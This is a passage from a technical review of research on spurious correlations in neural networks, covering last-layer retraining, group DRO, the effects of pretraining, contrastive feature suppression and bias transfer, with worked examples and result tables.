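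The table also shows that the original network scored about the same on malignant images with and without patches, which casts doubt on how much it relied on them. If it had treated a patch as strong evidence of benign skin, it should have done much worse on the malignant images with patches. The training set had 14,445 benign images and 1,914 malignant ones, so a general bias toward "benign" could explain both low scores. After retraining, accuracy is higher on images with patches in both classes. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones and so reveal the class.

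They also examined the classifier's last layer, where retraining set 96% of the weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. They interpret this as removing irrelevant features, but the evidence is weak because the ℓ1 penalty produces zeros by design and the ISIC validation set had only 240 images. Heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction showed more weight on the lesion after retraining, but the patch still contributed on some images.

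Le and colleagues then examined single neurons and found three kinds. Some responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and retraining had switched these off. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and retraining kept some of these. The examples are hand-picked, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the heat maps may be inaccurate and that the ISIC findings may not carry over to other data.

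One objection to measuring core-feature quality with a probe is that the same neurons may respond to both core and spurious features. A probe may then reach high accuracy while the classifier built on it still responds to the spurious feature. But mixing alone isn't enough to cause this. Suppose one activation equals c + s and another equals c − s, where c is the core signal and s the spurious one. Their sum is 2c, so a linear classifier can remove the spurious part completely. This doesn't work for a neuron that switches from responding to the lesion to responding to the patch whenever a patch is present. The neuron then carries no information about the lesion, and the classifier has to get that information from other neurons. A strong ℓ1 penalty can also make the spurious part harder to cancel, because canceling it requires weights on more activations.

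Worst-group accuracy after retraining is a partial test of which features the model uses. If the spurious feature still changed many decisions, accuracy would usually be lower on the minority groups. But accuracy can miss an influence that shifts the class scores without often changing the predicted class.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the core feature's influence directly on Dominoes, with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the class scores changed. Using a real half instead of a blank avoids the problem of the network treating the blank as a digit. The core effect percentage is the change from swapping the core half (the photograph), divided by the sum of the changes from swapping each half. If swapping the photograph changed the scores by 7 and swapping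 the digit changed them by 3, the core effect percentage would be 70%.

| Network | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
| Trained with no spurious correlation | 95.6% |
| Trained with the correlation (ERM) | 69.9% |
| ERM, last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| ERM, last layer and final convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| ERM, attention module and last layer retrained | 95.2% |

Retraining the last layer closed less than half of the gap to the network that never had a shortcut. Chew and Wang attribute the rest to average pooling, which turns each grid of activations into a single number. Before pooling, individual positions in the grid responded almost entirely to either the digit or the photograph, but averaging merged these responses. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns how much weight to give each position in each image, and trained it together with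 a new last layer on balanced data.

An attention module is a stronger probe than a linear layer, so its success could come from its extra capacity rather than from what the original network had learned. Chew and Wang also tried retraining the final convolutional layer, which has many more trainable parameters than the attention module, but this removed less of the digit's influence. Extra capacity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests that the original network had kept the core information in a cleaner form before pooling.

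The gain in accuracy was much smaller than the change in influence. The attention module scored 79.0% on minority groups in Dominoes, compared with 75.6% for ordinary last-layer retraining, and its gains on the other five benchmarks ranged from 1.2 to 4.0 points. The objection is right that a retrained classifier can keep responding to the spurious feature, but on these datasets the response changed relatively few answers. The attention module also depends on the two features being in different places. On colored digits, where the color covers the same pixels as the digit's shape, it did about as well as last-layer retraining.

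## Why group DRO barely improves the representation

Under ERM, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set get very little weight. Group DRO reweights the groups during training so that the one with the highest loss counts most. If a clearer representation of the bird would lower that loss, group DRO should produce one.

### The objective and the training loop

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a network with parameters θ, and let q_g be that group's weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. Group DRO looks for

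min over θ of [ max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ) ], summed over the groups.

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimizes the largest group loss. ERM minimizes the same sum with each q_g fixed at group g's share of the training data.

An earlier algorithm picked the worst group afresh at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs moves the weights gradually:

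1. Compute the average loss of each group in the current batch.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on θ, with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight.

The example below shows one update on Waterbirds, with invented losses, η = 0.5 and a starting weight of 0.25 for every group.

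| Group | Fixed weight under ERM | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.730 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
| Landbird on water | 0.038 | 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.24 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.012 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 0.42 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.220 | 0.3 | 1.16 | 0.18 |

The multipliers add up to 6.50, so waterbirds on land get a weight of 2.72 / 6.50 = 0.42, about 36 times their weight under ERM. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise their weight to 0.60.

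Low training loss on a small group also carries over poorly to new images. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO networks, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest Waterbirds group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. They therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

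### Group DRO needs a network that hasn't fitted everything

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two objectives in 2019 under three training regimes. The scores are worst-group test accuracies with the original last layer.

| Regime | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
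| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimizes both the average loss and the worst-group loss. The group weights also nearly stop changing, because each update multiplies them by exp(η × loss), which is close to 1 when the loss is close to 0. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement for such networks, although it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points in their own Waterbirds experiment.

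Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO.

### The comparison after last-layer retraining

Those gains could come from better features or from a better last layer. To find out which, Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with four objectives in 2022 and scored each network before and after retraining its last layer. Besides ERM and group DRO, they used class reweighting, which samples every class equally often, and group reweighting, which does the same for groups. They used six datasets, but the chest X-ray dataset has no group labels for its training images, so they could only compare ERM with class reweighting on it.

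For group DRO, they searched over learning rates, weight decay and C, and kept the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. They didn't tune the other methods this way, which favored group DRO. But they based the choice on accuracy measured before retraining, and the settings that maximize it may not give the best features.

| Dataset | ERM: base | ERM: retrained | Group DRO, early-stopped: base | Group DRO, early-stopped: retrained | Best robust method, retrained |
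|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 (group reweighting) |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 (group DRO, early-stopped) |
| WILDS-FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 | 42.5 (group DRO, early-stopped) |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 73.3 (group DRO, early-stopped) |
| CivilComments | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 80.2 (group DRO, full training) |
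| CXR-14 (AUC) | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – | 72.5 (class reweighting) |

On Waterbirds, group DRO leads ERM by almost 22 points before retraining and trails it by about one point afterward. (The paper's main text gives slightly different roundings: 68.8% for ERM, and 90.6% and 90% for group DRO.) On CelebA, group DRO's lead shrinks from 46.6 points to 1.7, which is the largest gain over ERM that any robust method keeps after retraining on any dataset.

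The CelebA gain, from 89.4% to 91.1%, may be real. It removes about a sixth of the errors, and the standard deviation over three runs was 0.9 points for ERM and 0.1 for group DRO. The group DRO results on the satellite images and the two text datasets have no error bars, so the gains of 0.7 to 1.4 points there are weak evidence of improvement.

Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by weighting the features better in the last layer. They also retrained the last layer of many separate group DRO networks. Retraining often raised worst-group accuracy where it had been low, but outside the satellite data it didn't improve the best networks, which evidently already had a nearly optimal last layer.

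On CivilComments, however, retraining lowered the score of early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%. The original last layer used the same features, so the retrained score understates their quality by at least 3 points. If we use the higher of each network's original and retrained scores, group DRO leads ERM by 1.6 points on CivilComments and 0.9 on MultiNLI, and trails by 0.4 on Waterbirds. Because retrained scores can be off by 3 points, they can't establish that the two sets of features are equally good. They show only that any difference is small compared with the 19 to 47 points between the original scores on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

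### What early stopping and weight decay change

Early stopping greatly improved the robust methods' original scores and had much less effect on their features.

| Method and dataset | Base, full training | Base, early-stopped | Retrained, full training | Retrained, early-stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 68.5 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 66.3 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
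| Group DRO, CivilComments | 70.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| Group reweighting, CelebA | 49.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 89.8 |
| Group reweighting, CivilComments | 73.5 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 77.0 |

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that networks may put more weight on spurious features late in training while keeping the core information in the representation. Their results during training support this. With ERM, the retrained score came close to its best within five epochs (passes through the training set) on every dataset and then stayed roughly level, even where the original score fell. With group DRO, the retrained score declined somewhat on Waterbirds during long training, but less than the original score did.

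Group reweighting on CelebA is the clearest exception. After full training, its retrained score was 4 points below ERM's, the largest gap between ERM and any robust method in the comparison. Early stopping closed the gap. Overfitting to the rarest group is a plausible cause. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training images, sampling the groups equally draws each of the 1,387 images of blond men about 29 times per epoch. On CivilComments, by contrast, all three robust methods had slightly worse features when stopped early.

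Weight decay also affects worst-group accuracy differently before and after retraining. With ERM on CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterward. Some weight decay seemed to improve the features on only one image dataset, the satellite data. These tests used a weight decay of at most 0.01, far below the 1.0 that Sagawa and colleagues used for group DRO on Waterbirds.

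Izmailov and colleagues tried much larger weight decay values for BERT on MultiNLI, though these aren't comparable with the values for images because BERT uses a different optimizer. A weight decay of 1 changed the retrained score only from 73.8% to 74.6%. A value of 3 cut the score to 66.0% and raised probe accuracy for the spurious negation words from 83.6% to 94.4%. At 10, the retrained score was 39.9%. Strong regularization can damage the representation of the core feature, even though group DRO sometimes needs strong regularization to predict well.

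### Repeated images and fading weights

Group DRO may barely improve the representation because reweighting adds no new minority images. With equal sampling of the groups in Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times per epoch instead of once, but there are still only 56 such images. A network can lower its loss on them by memorizing them, without learning anything that helps with other birds. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained group DRO network classified every training group perfectly but got only 76.9% accuracy on its worst test group.

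In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 after removing some of the images of one class, and reweighted the loss to compensate. The networks still favored the class with more images, so the extra weight didn't make up for the missing examples. But the experiment reweighted classes and measured predictions, so it doesn't show how reweighting minority groups affects features. A direct test would train one network on repeated minority images and another on the same number of new ones, then retrain the last layer of each and compare the results.

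Another explanation is that weights lose their effect once the network has fitted the training data, which was Byrd and Lipton's main finding. They used class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs. The weights strongly affected the share of images that the networks labelled as dogs early on, but this effect faded. By the end, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, and networks that differed only in their random seed agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the random variation.)

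The reason is easiest to see from the loss of a single example. Let m be its margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the other. For large margins, the logistic loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 256 therefore acts like reducing the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. This is more than half of a margin of 10 but only about half a percent of a margin of 1,000. When a network can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing the margins, so the effect of any fixed weight eventually becomes negligible. For linear models, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

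Byrd and Lipton found that the importance weights kept part of their effect under weight decay, which limits this growth, but not under dropout, which doesn't. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account based on the same tendency of gradient descent. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern on synthetic data and CIFAR-10, including the difference between weight decay and dropout.

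The fading effect of the weights helps explain why group DRO often needs regularization to improve predictions, but it doesn't explain well why the features barely improve. On several datasets, early-stopped group DRO performed far better than ERM before retraining, so its weights clearly still had an effect, yet its features were hardly better than ERM's.

The training lengths also match poorly. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, BERT needed more than 100 epochs before the effect of extreme weights settled, while Izmailov and colleagues trained it for 10. Byrd and Lipton also found that the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs on a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales activations. The ResNet-50 in the feature comparison also uses batch normalization.

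Group DRO also differs from fixed weighting because its weights change with the losses. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. They also gave a non-convex example in which no fixed weights do this. On MultiNLI, sampling the groups equally gave 64.8% accuracy on the worst group, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Results about fixed weights may therefore only partly apply to group DRO.

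### A shared starting point and an easier repair

All the networks in the feature comparison began with pretrained weights, which may explain why they ended up with similar features. The evidence for this is strong on Waterbirds, where ImageNet features alone score 88.2% after last-layer retraining, and ERM training raised this to only 92.9% in the same experiment. Training added so little that the choice of objective could hardly matter.

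Fine-tuning accounts for much more of the final score on MultiNLI. In a separate experiment, Izmailov and colleagues got 37.4% worst-group accuracy by retraining the last layer of a pretrained BERT, and 73.8% after ERM fine-tuning. Yet early-stopped group DRO scored within a point of ERM on this dataset. This can't be because the features were fully learned before fine-tuning, though the pretrained weights may still limit which features fine-tuning can easily build.

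Another possible reason is that changing the last layer is an easier way to lower the worst group's loss. In the toy model with one core and one spurious coordinate, changing the last-layer weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0) corrects every minority example without changing the representation. The loss in every group then becomes small, which leaves little gradient to improve the feature extractor. This explanation is consistent with the nearly optimal last layers of the best group DRO runs, but Izmailov and colleagues didn't test it. It could be tested by training with group DRO while holding the last layer fixed and checking whether the features improve more.

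### Better features under domain shift

Group DRO's features did look better in another setting. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) used three image datasets in which the same classes appear in four domains, such as sketches, paintings and photographs. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the other three, then retrained the last layer on the held-out domain and measured accuracy there. They also tested invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is designed to learn only features whose relation to the label is stable across domains.

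| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Group DRO minus ERM, by domain left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (7 classes) | 91.7% | 93.0% | 72.4% | −0.5 to +2.9 |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 76.6% | 78.6% | 48.3% | +0.7 to +3.2 |
| VLCS (5 classes) | 83.3% | 83.5% | 64.4% | −1.0 to +1.2 |

Group DRO did better than ERM in nine of the twelve cases, tied in one and did worse in two. The VLCS difference is negligible, but the gain on Office-Home appears in every domain. Ye and colleagues report no error bars, and the twelve cases share much of their training data, so the results aren't independent.

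These tests also have no specific spurious feature to ignore, and they measure average accuracy in a new domain rather than accuracy on the worst group. Each group is a whole domain, so the hardest group probably had many more distinct images than the hardest group in Waterbirds. That might be why group DRO improved the features more, although its gains of 1 to 2 points are about the size of its best gain in Izmailov and colleagues' comparison.

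IRM scored 19 to 28 points lower than ERM in these tests, which shows that the training objective can change the features a great deal. Ye and colleagues used default settings, so better tuning might reduce the gap. They also report that CVaR-DRO and JTT, two robust methods that don't need group labels, can give much worse features than ERM when labels are noisy. Group DRO differs from methods designed to alter the features directly because it only changes how much each group counts.

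### Newer comparisons and training from scratch

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether group DRO or last-layer retraining works better in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting biased image classifiers when training data is scarce and the spurious correlation is very strong. Every method started from the same biased network, and group DRO generally corrected it better than last-layer retraining did.

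This doesn't necessarily mean that group DRO produced better features. The validation data had the same strong correlation as the training data, so there were few minority images for choosing settings. The small minority groups also limited the size of the balanced set needed for last-layer retraining, so the new last layer may have had too few examples. Retraining the last layer of the group DRO networks on the same data would help separate the effect of the features from that of having few examples.

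Chew and Wang's findings are closer to the 2022 result. They added an attention module to networks already trained with ERM, and it often outperformed the strongest methods that use group labels during training, including group DRO. The ERM networks must therefore have kept much of the core information. However, the module uses activations from before pooling, so ordinary last-layer retraining may miss differences between ERM and group DRO at that earlier stage.

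The main limitation of the 2022 comparison is that it tested group DRO only on pretrained networks. Izmailov and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, but only with ERM. Group DRO might matter more when training starts from random weights, because the network has to learn the core feature from the task's own images, and group DRO's weighting of the groups could influence which features form first. It might also matter less, because 56 waterbirds on land are very few examples for learning what a waterbird looks like. Training with all four objectives from random weights, with the same retraining afterward, would show which effect is larger.

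## How pretraining shapes core features

Pretraining can improve the representation of a core feature in two ways. The network may already represent the feature before it trains on the biased data, so that the task needs only a new last layer. Or the pretrained weights may make the feature easier to learn from the biased data than it would be from random weights. Retraining the last layer before any fine-tuning (further training on the task's own data) measures the first effect. Comparing fine-tuned networks with and without pretraining measures both effects together.

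### Before and after fine-tuning

In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues made both comparisons. They retrained the last layers of many pretrained image networks, then trained the same networks on the target data with ERM and retrained the last layers again. Most of the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, or ImageNet-22k, a larger dataset with about 22,000.

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning raised the score of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k from 88.2% to 92.9%. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, scored 94.0% before fine-tuning and 94.3% after it. Fine-tuning removed about 40% of the ResNet's errors but almost none of the ConvNext's. Before its feature extractor had trained on any Waterbirds images, the ConvNext already had better features than the fine-tuned ResNet.

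The choice of pretraining mattered more than training on Waterbirds. A ConvNext Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k, with further supervised training on ImageNet-1k, reached 97.2% after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. That is about 3 points higher than the ConvNext without the ImageNet-1k training, which gained only 0.3 points from fine-tuning on Waterbirds.

Fine-tuning contributed more on the other image datasets, where it improved every network's retrained score. On CelebA, the best extractor without fine-tuning scored 88.3% and the best fine-tuned one 92.2%. These were different networks, so the 3.9-point gap doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improved either one. The 88.3% also overstates what pretraining contributed, because a model can learn hair color from the balanced validation images.

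### Waterbirds as a test of feature learning

Izmailov and colleagues point out that many of the bird types in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k. To classify those species in pretraining, a network has to produce activations that a linear layer can separate by species. A new last layer then only has to sort the species into waterbirds and landbirds. Pretraining also requires the network to distinguish classes that share a background, such as two seabirds that both appear over water.

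Izmailov and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers shouldn't use Waterbirds as their main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. Researchers can still use it to test whether a method finds good last-layer weights for features that already exist.

The grey-background experiment shows that training with a perfect correlation preserved bird features, but it doesn't show that such training can create them.

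A network without pretraining does far worse. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights, its retrained worst-group accuracy was 56%, compared with 94% when starting from supervised ImageNet weights and 50% for guessing. They used the same default settings for all the networks, and these may suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch, so better tuning could narrow the gap. But Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which is very few for learning to recognize birds without pretraining, with or without a spurious correlation.

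Tasks that look less like the pretraining data make better tests. Izmailov and colleagues included satellite images and chest X-rays because a network can't rely as heavily on features learned from ordinary photographs to classify them.

### A feature that becomes easier to learn

The clearest evidence for the second effect comes from MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words are the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy for classifiers fitted to the final representation, first for the sentence relation and then for the presence of a negation word. DeBERTa is a later language model with a design similar to BERT's.

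| What the classifier reads | BERT-Base, random weights | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | DeBERTa-Base | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relation, before fine-tuning | – | 37.4% | 34.4% | 58.5% | 61.8% |
| Sentence relation, after fine-tuning | 45.4% | 73.8% | 76.6% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Negation word, before fine-tuning | – | 69.9% | 57.6% | 77.0% | 66.4% |
| Negation word, after fine-tuning | 94.9% | 83.6% | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |

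With three classes, random guessing is 33.3% accurate, so a linear classifier could extract almost no information about the sentence relation from BERT-Base before fine-tuning. Yet after fine-tuning, the pretrained BERT-Base scored 28 points higher than the one that started from random weights. Pretraining helped mainly by making the relation easier to learn during fine-tuning.

BERT might have held the information in its activations for individual words, which the classifier doesn't receive, so the low starting scores don't prove that the information was missing. Fine-tuning would still have had to bring it into the final representation, whereas the random network had no such information.

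A higher score before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a higher score afterward. BERT-Large started 3 points below BERT-Base and finished almost 3 points above it. Comparing only their frozen features would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for this task.

Without pretraining, BERT learned the shortcut much better than the task. Its final representation allowed 94.9% accuracy on negation words but only 45.4% on the relation between the sentences. Detecting a word like "never" is easier than working out the relation, which requires understanding both sentences. This fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that the relative ease of extracting two features helps predict which one a network will use. Pretraining may help by reducing the easier feature's advantage.

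The choice of pretraining text mattered less. After fine-tuning, a multilingual BERT pretrained on Wikipedia reached 72.0% and the version pretrained on English Wikipedia and books reached 73.8%, both far above 45.4%.

### Pretraining with and without labels

Pretraining can produce useful features without ImageNet labels. Izmailov and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained by three self-supervised methods, which need no labels. Each method makes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to represent them similarly. SimCLR also pushes the representations of different images apart. DINO trains the network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, and Barlow Twins discourages different activations from carrying the same information.

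The table gives retrained scores after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | WILDS-FMOW | CXR-14 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 86% | 28% | 69% |
| Supervised ImageNet | 94% | 88% | 44% | 73% |
| DINO | 89% | 89% | 40% | 74% |
| SimCLR | 85% | 89% | 41% | 72% |
| Barlow Twins | 88% | 87% | 45% | 68% |

Izmailov and colleagues call supervised pretraining preferable but self-supervised methods highly competitive. Supervised pretraining has a clear lead only on Waterbirds, by 5 to 9 points. On each of the other datasets, at least one self-supervised method scores slightly higher. These small gaps mean little, because supervised ResNet-50s scored 91.1%, 92.9% and 94% on Waterbirds in different experiments in the same paper. The Waterbirds lead is larger than that variation, but it may come from pretraining on bird labels more than from any general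 advantage of labels.

The benefit of pretraining also varies between datasets. On CelebA, networks trained from random initialization trail pretrained ones by only 1 to 3 points. CelebA has about 163,000 training images and a core feature that depends largely on color, so a network can learn it without much help. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because MultiNLI has about 206,000 training examples and pretraining still added 28 points. Pretraining seems to help more when the core feature is hard to learn.

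### Self-supervised training on the biased data

In those experiments, the network was trained on ImageNet with self-supervised learning before it was exposed to the spurious correlation. In *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022) instead trained feature extractors directly on the biased data. They used Shah and colleagues' images, each of which joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In the training data, a 0 always appeared with an automobile and a 1 with a plane.

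In one study, researchers compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods and four autoencoders, which learn to compress the input and reconstruct it. After training, they froze each feature extractor and fitted two last layers, one on the correlated images and one on images with random pairings. They then tested how well each last layer identified the photograph in randomly paired images.

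For each extractor, let A be accuracy on correlated test images with the first last layer, B its accuracy on randomly paired images, and C the accuracy of the second last layer on randomly paired images. The total fall in accuracy splits into two parts:

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C).

The first part is what a new last layer recovers, and the second is what remains lost with the existing features.

| Training method | A | B | C | Recovered, C − B | Still lost, A − C |
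|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% | 0.8 | 47.6 |
| Self-supervised, average | 99.8% | 51.3% | 86.1% | 34.8 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoders, average | 99.9% | 50.6% | 79.9% | 29.3 | 20.0 |

(A and B follow from the three figures that Shi and colleagues report.) All three approaches score at about chance when the last layer is fitted on correlated data. Refitting that layer shows that the self-supervised extractors had kept much of the information in the photograph, while the supervised ones had kept almost none that a linear classifier could use.

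Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Supervised training can stop once it has found one feature that predicts the label, but a self-supervised method or an autoencoder has to represent the input, including the photograph. They also created strong correlations between the label and the source of the image in tissue and satellite datasets, and they report the same advantage there for methods that train without labels.

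This helps explain why supervised pretraining did well on ImageNet. No single easy cue separates all thousand ImageNet classes, whereas a handwritten digit is enough to separate the two classes in the digit task. However, Shi and colleagues froze the extractors after self-supervised training, so the result doesn't establish that the photograph would remain readable if the network were then trained on the biased labels.

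### How contrastive pretraining can miss a feature

Self-supervised training can also settle for an easy feature. This problem is best documented for contrastive methods such as SimCLR, which learn to pick out the other view of the same image from among views of different images. For one view, let s⁺ be the similarity of its output to that of the matching view, and let sᵢ be its similarity to the output for another image. The loss is

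−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ],

where the sum runs over the other images. The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. Any feature that both views share and that differs between images can lower this loss. If one feature already tells the images apart, the loss provides little reason to learn another.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that a network can minimize the contrastive loss while ignoring some features. With infinitely many comparison images, the loss has two terms. One rewards identical outputs for the two views of an image, and the other rewards outputs that spread evenly over a sphere. Suppose an image has independent color and shape features, each evenly distributed over a sphere. A network that outputs only the color minimizes both terms, and so does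 a network that outputs only the shape.

The proof assumes idealized features and doesn't show which solution training will find. To investigate this, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR networks with different settings on images that varied in color, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on color but more on shape and texture. They trained seven more networks on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, and those with a lower loss tended to recognize the digits better and the objects worse. Reducing the contrastive loss could therefore make a network learn the harder features less well.

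### Large digits, small digits and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, measured the effect by placing two handwritten digits on one canvas. They kept the first digit at 20 × 20 pixels and varied the size of the second. After training a ResNet-18, they fitted a linear classifier to recognize the smaller, 20 × 20 digits shown alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on these digits.

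| Width of the second digit | Supervised | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
| 40 pixels | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 16.6% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR's recognition of the first digit fell from near-perfect to almost the level of an untrained network, while its recognition of the larger digit stayed at about 99%. The first digit was the same size throughout, so the fall comes from competition with the larger one.

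Chen and colleagues call this feature suppression. In a stricter sense, suppression means that training makes a feature less readable than it was in the same network before training. The small digit doesn't meet that definition, because 20.3% is still slightly above the untrained network's 16.5%. SimCLR failed to learn the digit, which was already hard to read before training.

A lower temperature preserved the small digit for longer, but results were about one point worse when the digits were the same size. Robinson and colleagues found a more serious trade-off with color, shape and texture. Lower temperatures and more similar comparison images made shape and texture easier to read but color harder. According to their theory, when all the images in a comparison share the same color, color can't help tell them apart, so the best solution discards it.

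In another experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra input channels, written in binary and identical in both views. On CIFAR-10, a shortcut of fewer than 15 bits was enough to degrade SimCLR's features so much that the network ignored the picture entirely. Larger batches and other contrastive losses didn't prevent this.

Fifteen random bits are enough to identify the matching view almost always in a batch of 1,024 images. They give 32,768 possible codes, so the chance that a given image shares its code with another is only about 3%. Each additional bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch would also have to double to keep collisions equally common. Chen and colleagues estimate that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images.

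The same bits had much less effect on a variational autoencoder, a network that has to reconstruct its input. This agrees with the relatively good autoencoder results in Shi and colleagues' digit task. But it doesn't by itself explain why SimCLR also did well there, even though the digit was an easy cue. The reason may be that SimCLR trains on random crops. Each image had a digit on one half and a photograph on the other, so some crops contained little of the digit and the network needed the photograph too. When Chen and colleagues pasted digits onto ImageNet images, they repeated each digit in nine places, which left it visible in most crops. Object recognition then fell sharply as they increased the number of different digits in the training set. Neither paper directly tested whether cropping explains these results.

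Augmentation probably also explains why SimCLR pretraining gave useful features on ordinary ImageNet. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colors, so a network can often match them by color alone. SimCLR changes the colors at random to prevent this, and Chen and colleagues note that its features are significantly worse without this step. The method works well when its designers know which easy cues to remove, but offers less protection against cues they didn't anticipate.

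Feature suppression may also affect CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) connects suppression to an earlier observation that CLIP can assign unreasonably similar representations to images with different content. If a caption mentions a bird but not its beak, for instance, training does not directly reward the network for representing the beak. Similar representations are only indirect evidence of suppression, but a direct test would check whether a classifier can still predict the detail omitted from the caption using the frozen representation.

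### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Pretraining can also pass on spurious features of its own. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a linear classifier. For an example x with label y, gradient descent changes the weights w by an amount proportional to

(σ(w·x) − y) x,

where σ(w·x) is the predicted probability. Suppose pretraining has left a weight of 3 on a coordinate that detects yellow squares. If no image in the new task contains a yellow square, that coordinate is always 0, so its part of the update is 0 as well. The weight is still 3 after fine-tuning, and a yellow square can change the prediction whenever one appears.

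To test this in deep networks, they added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and transferred the network to other image datasets. They measured how often adding the square turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. As a control, they ran the same test on networks pretrained on unaltered ImageNet, because a square can also cause errors by covering part of the picture.

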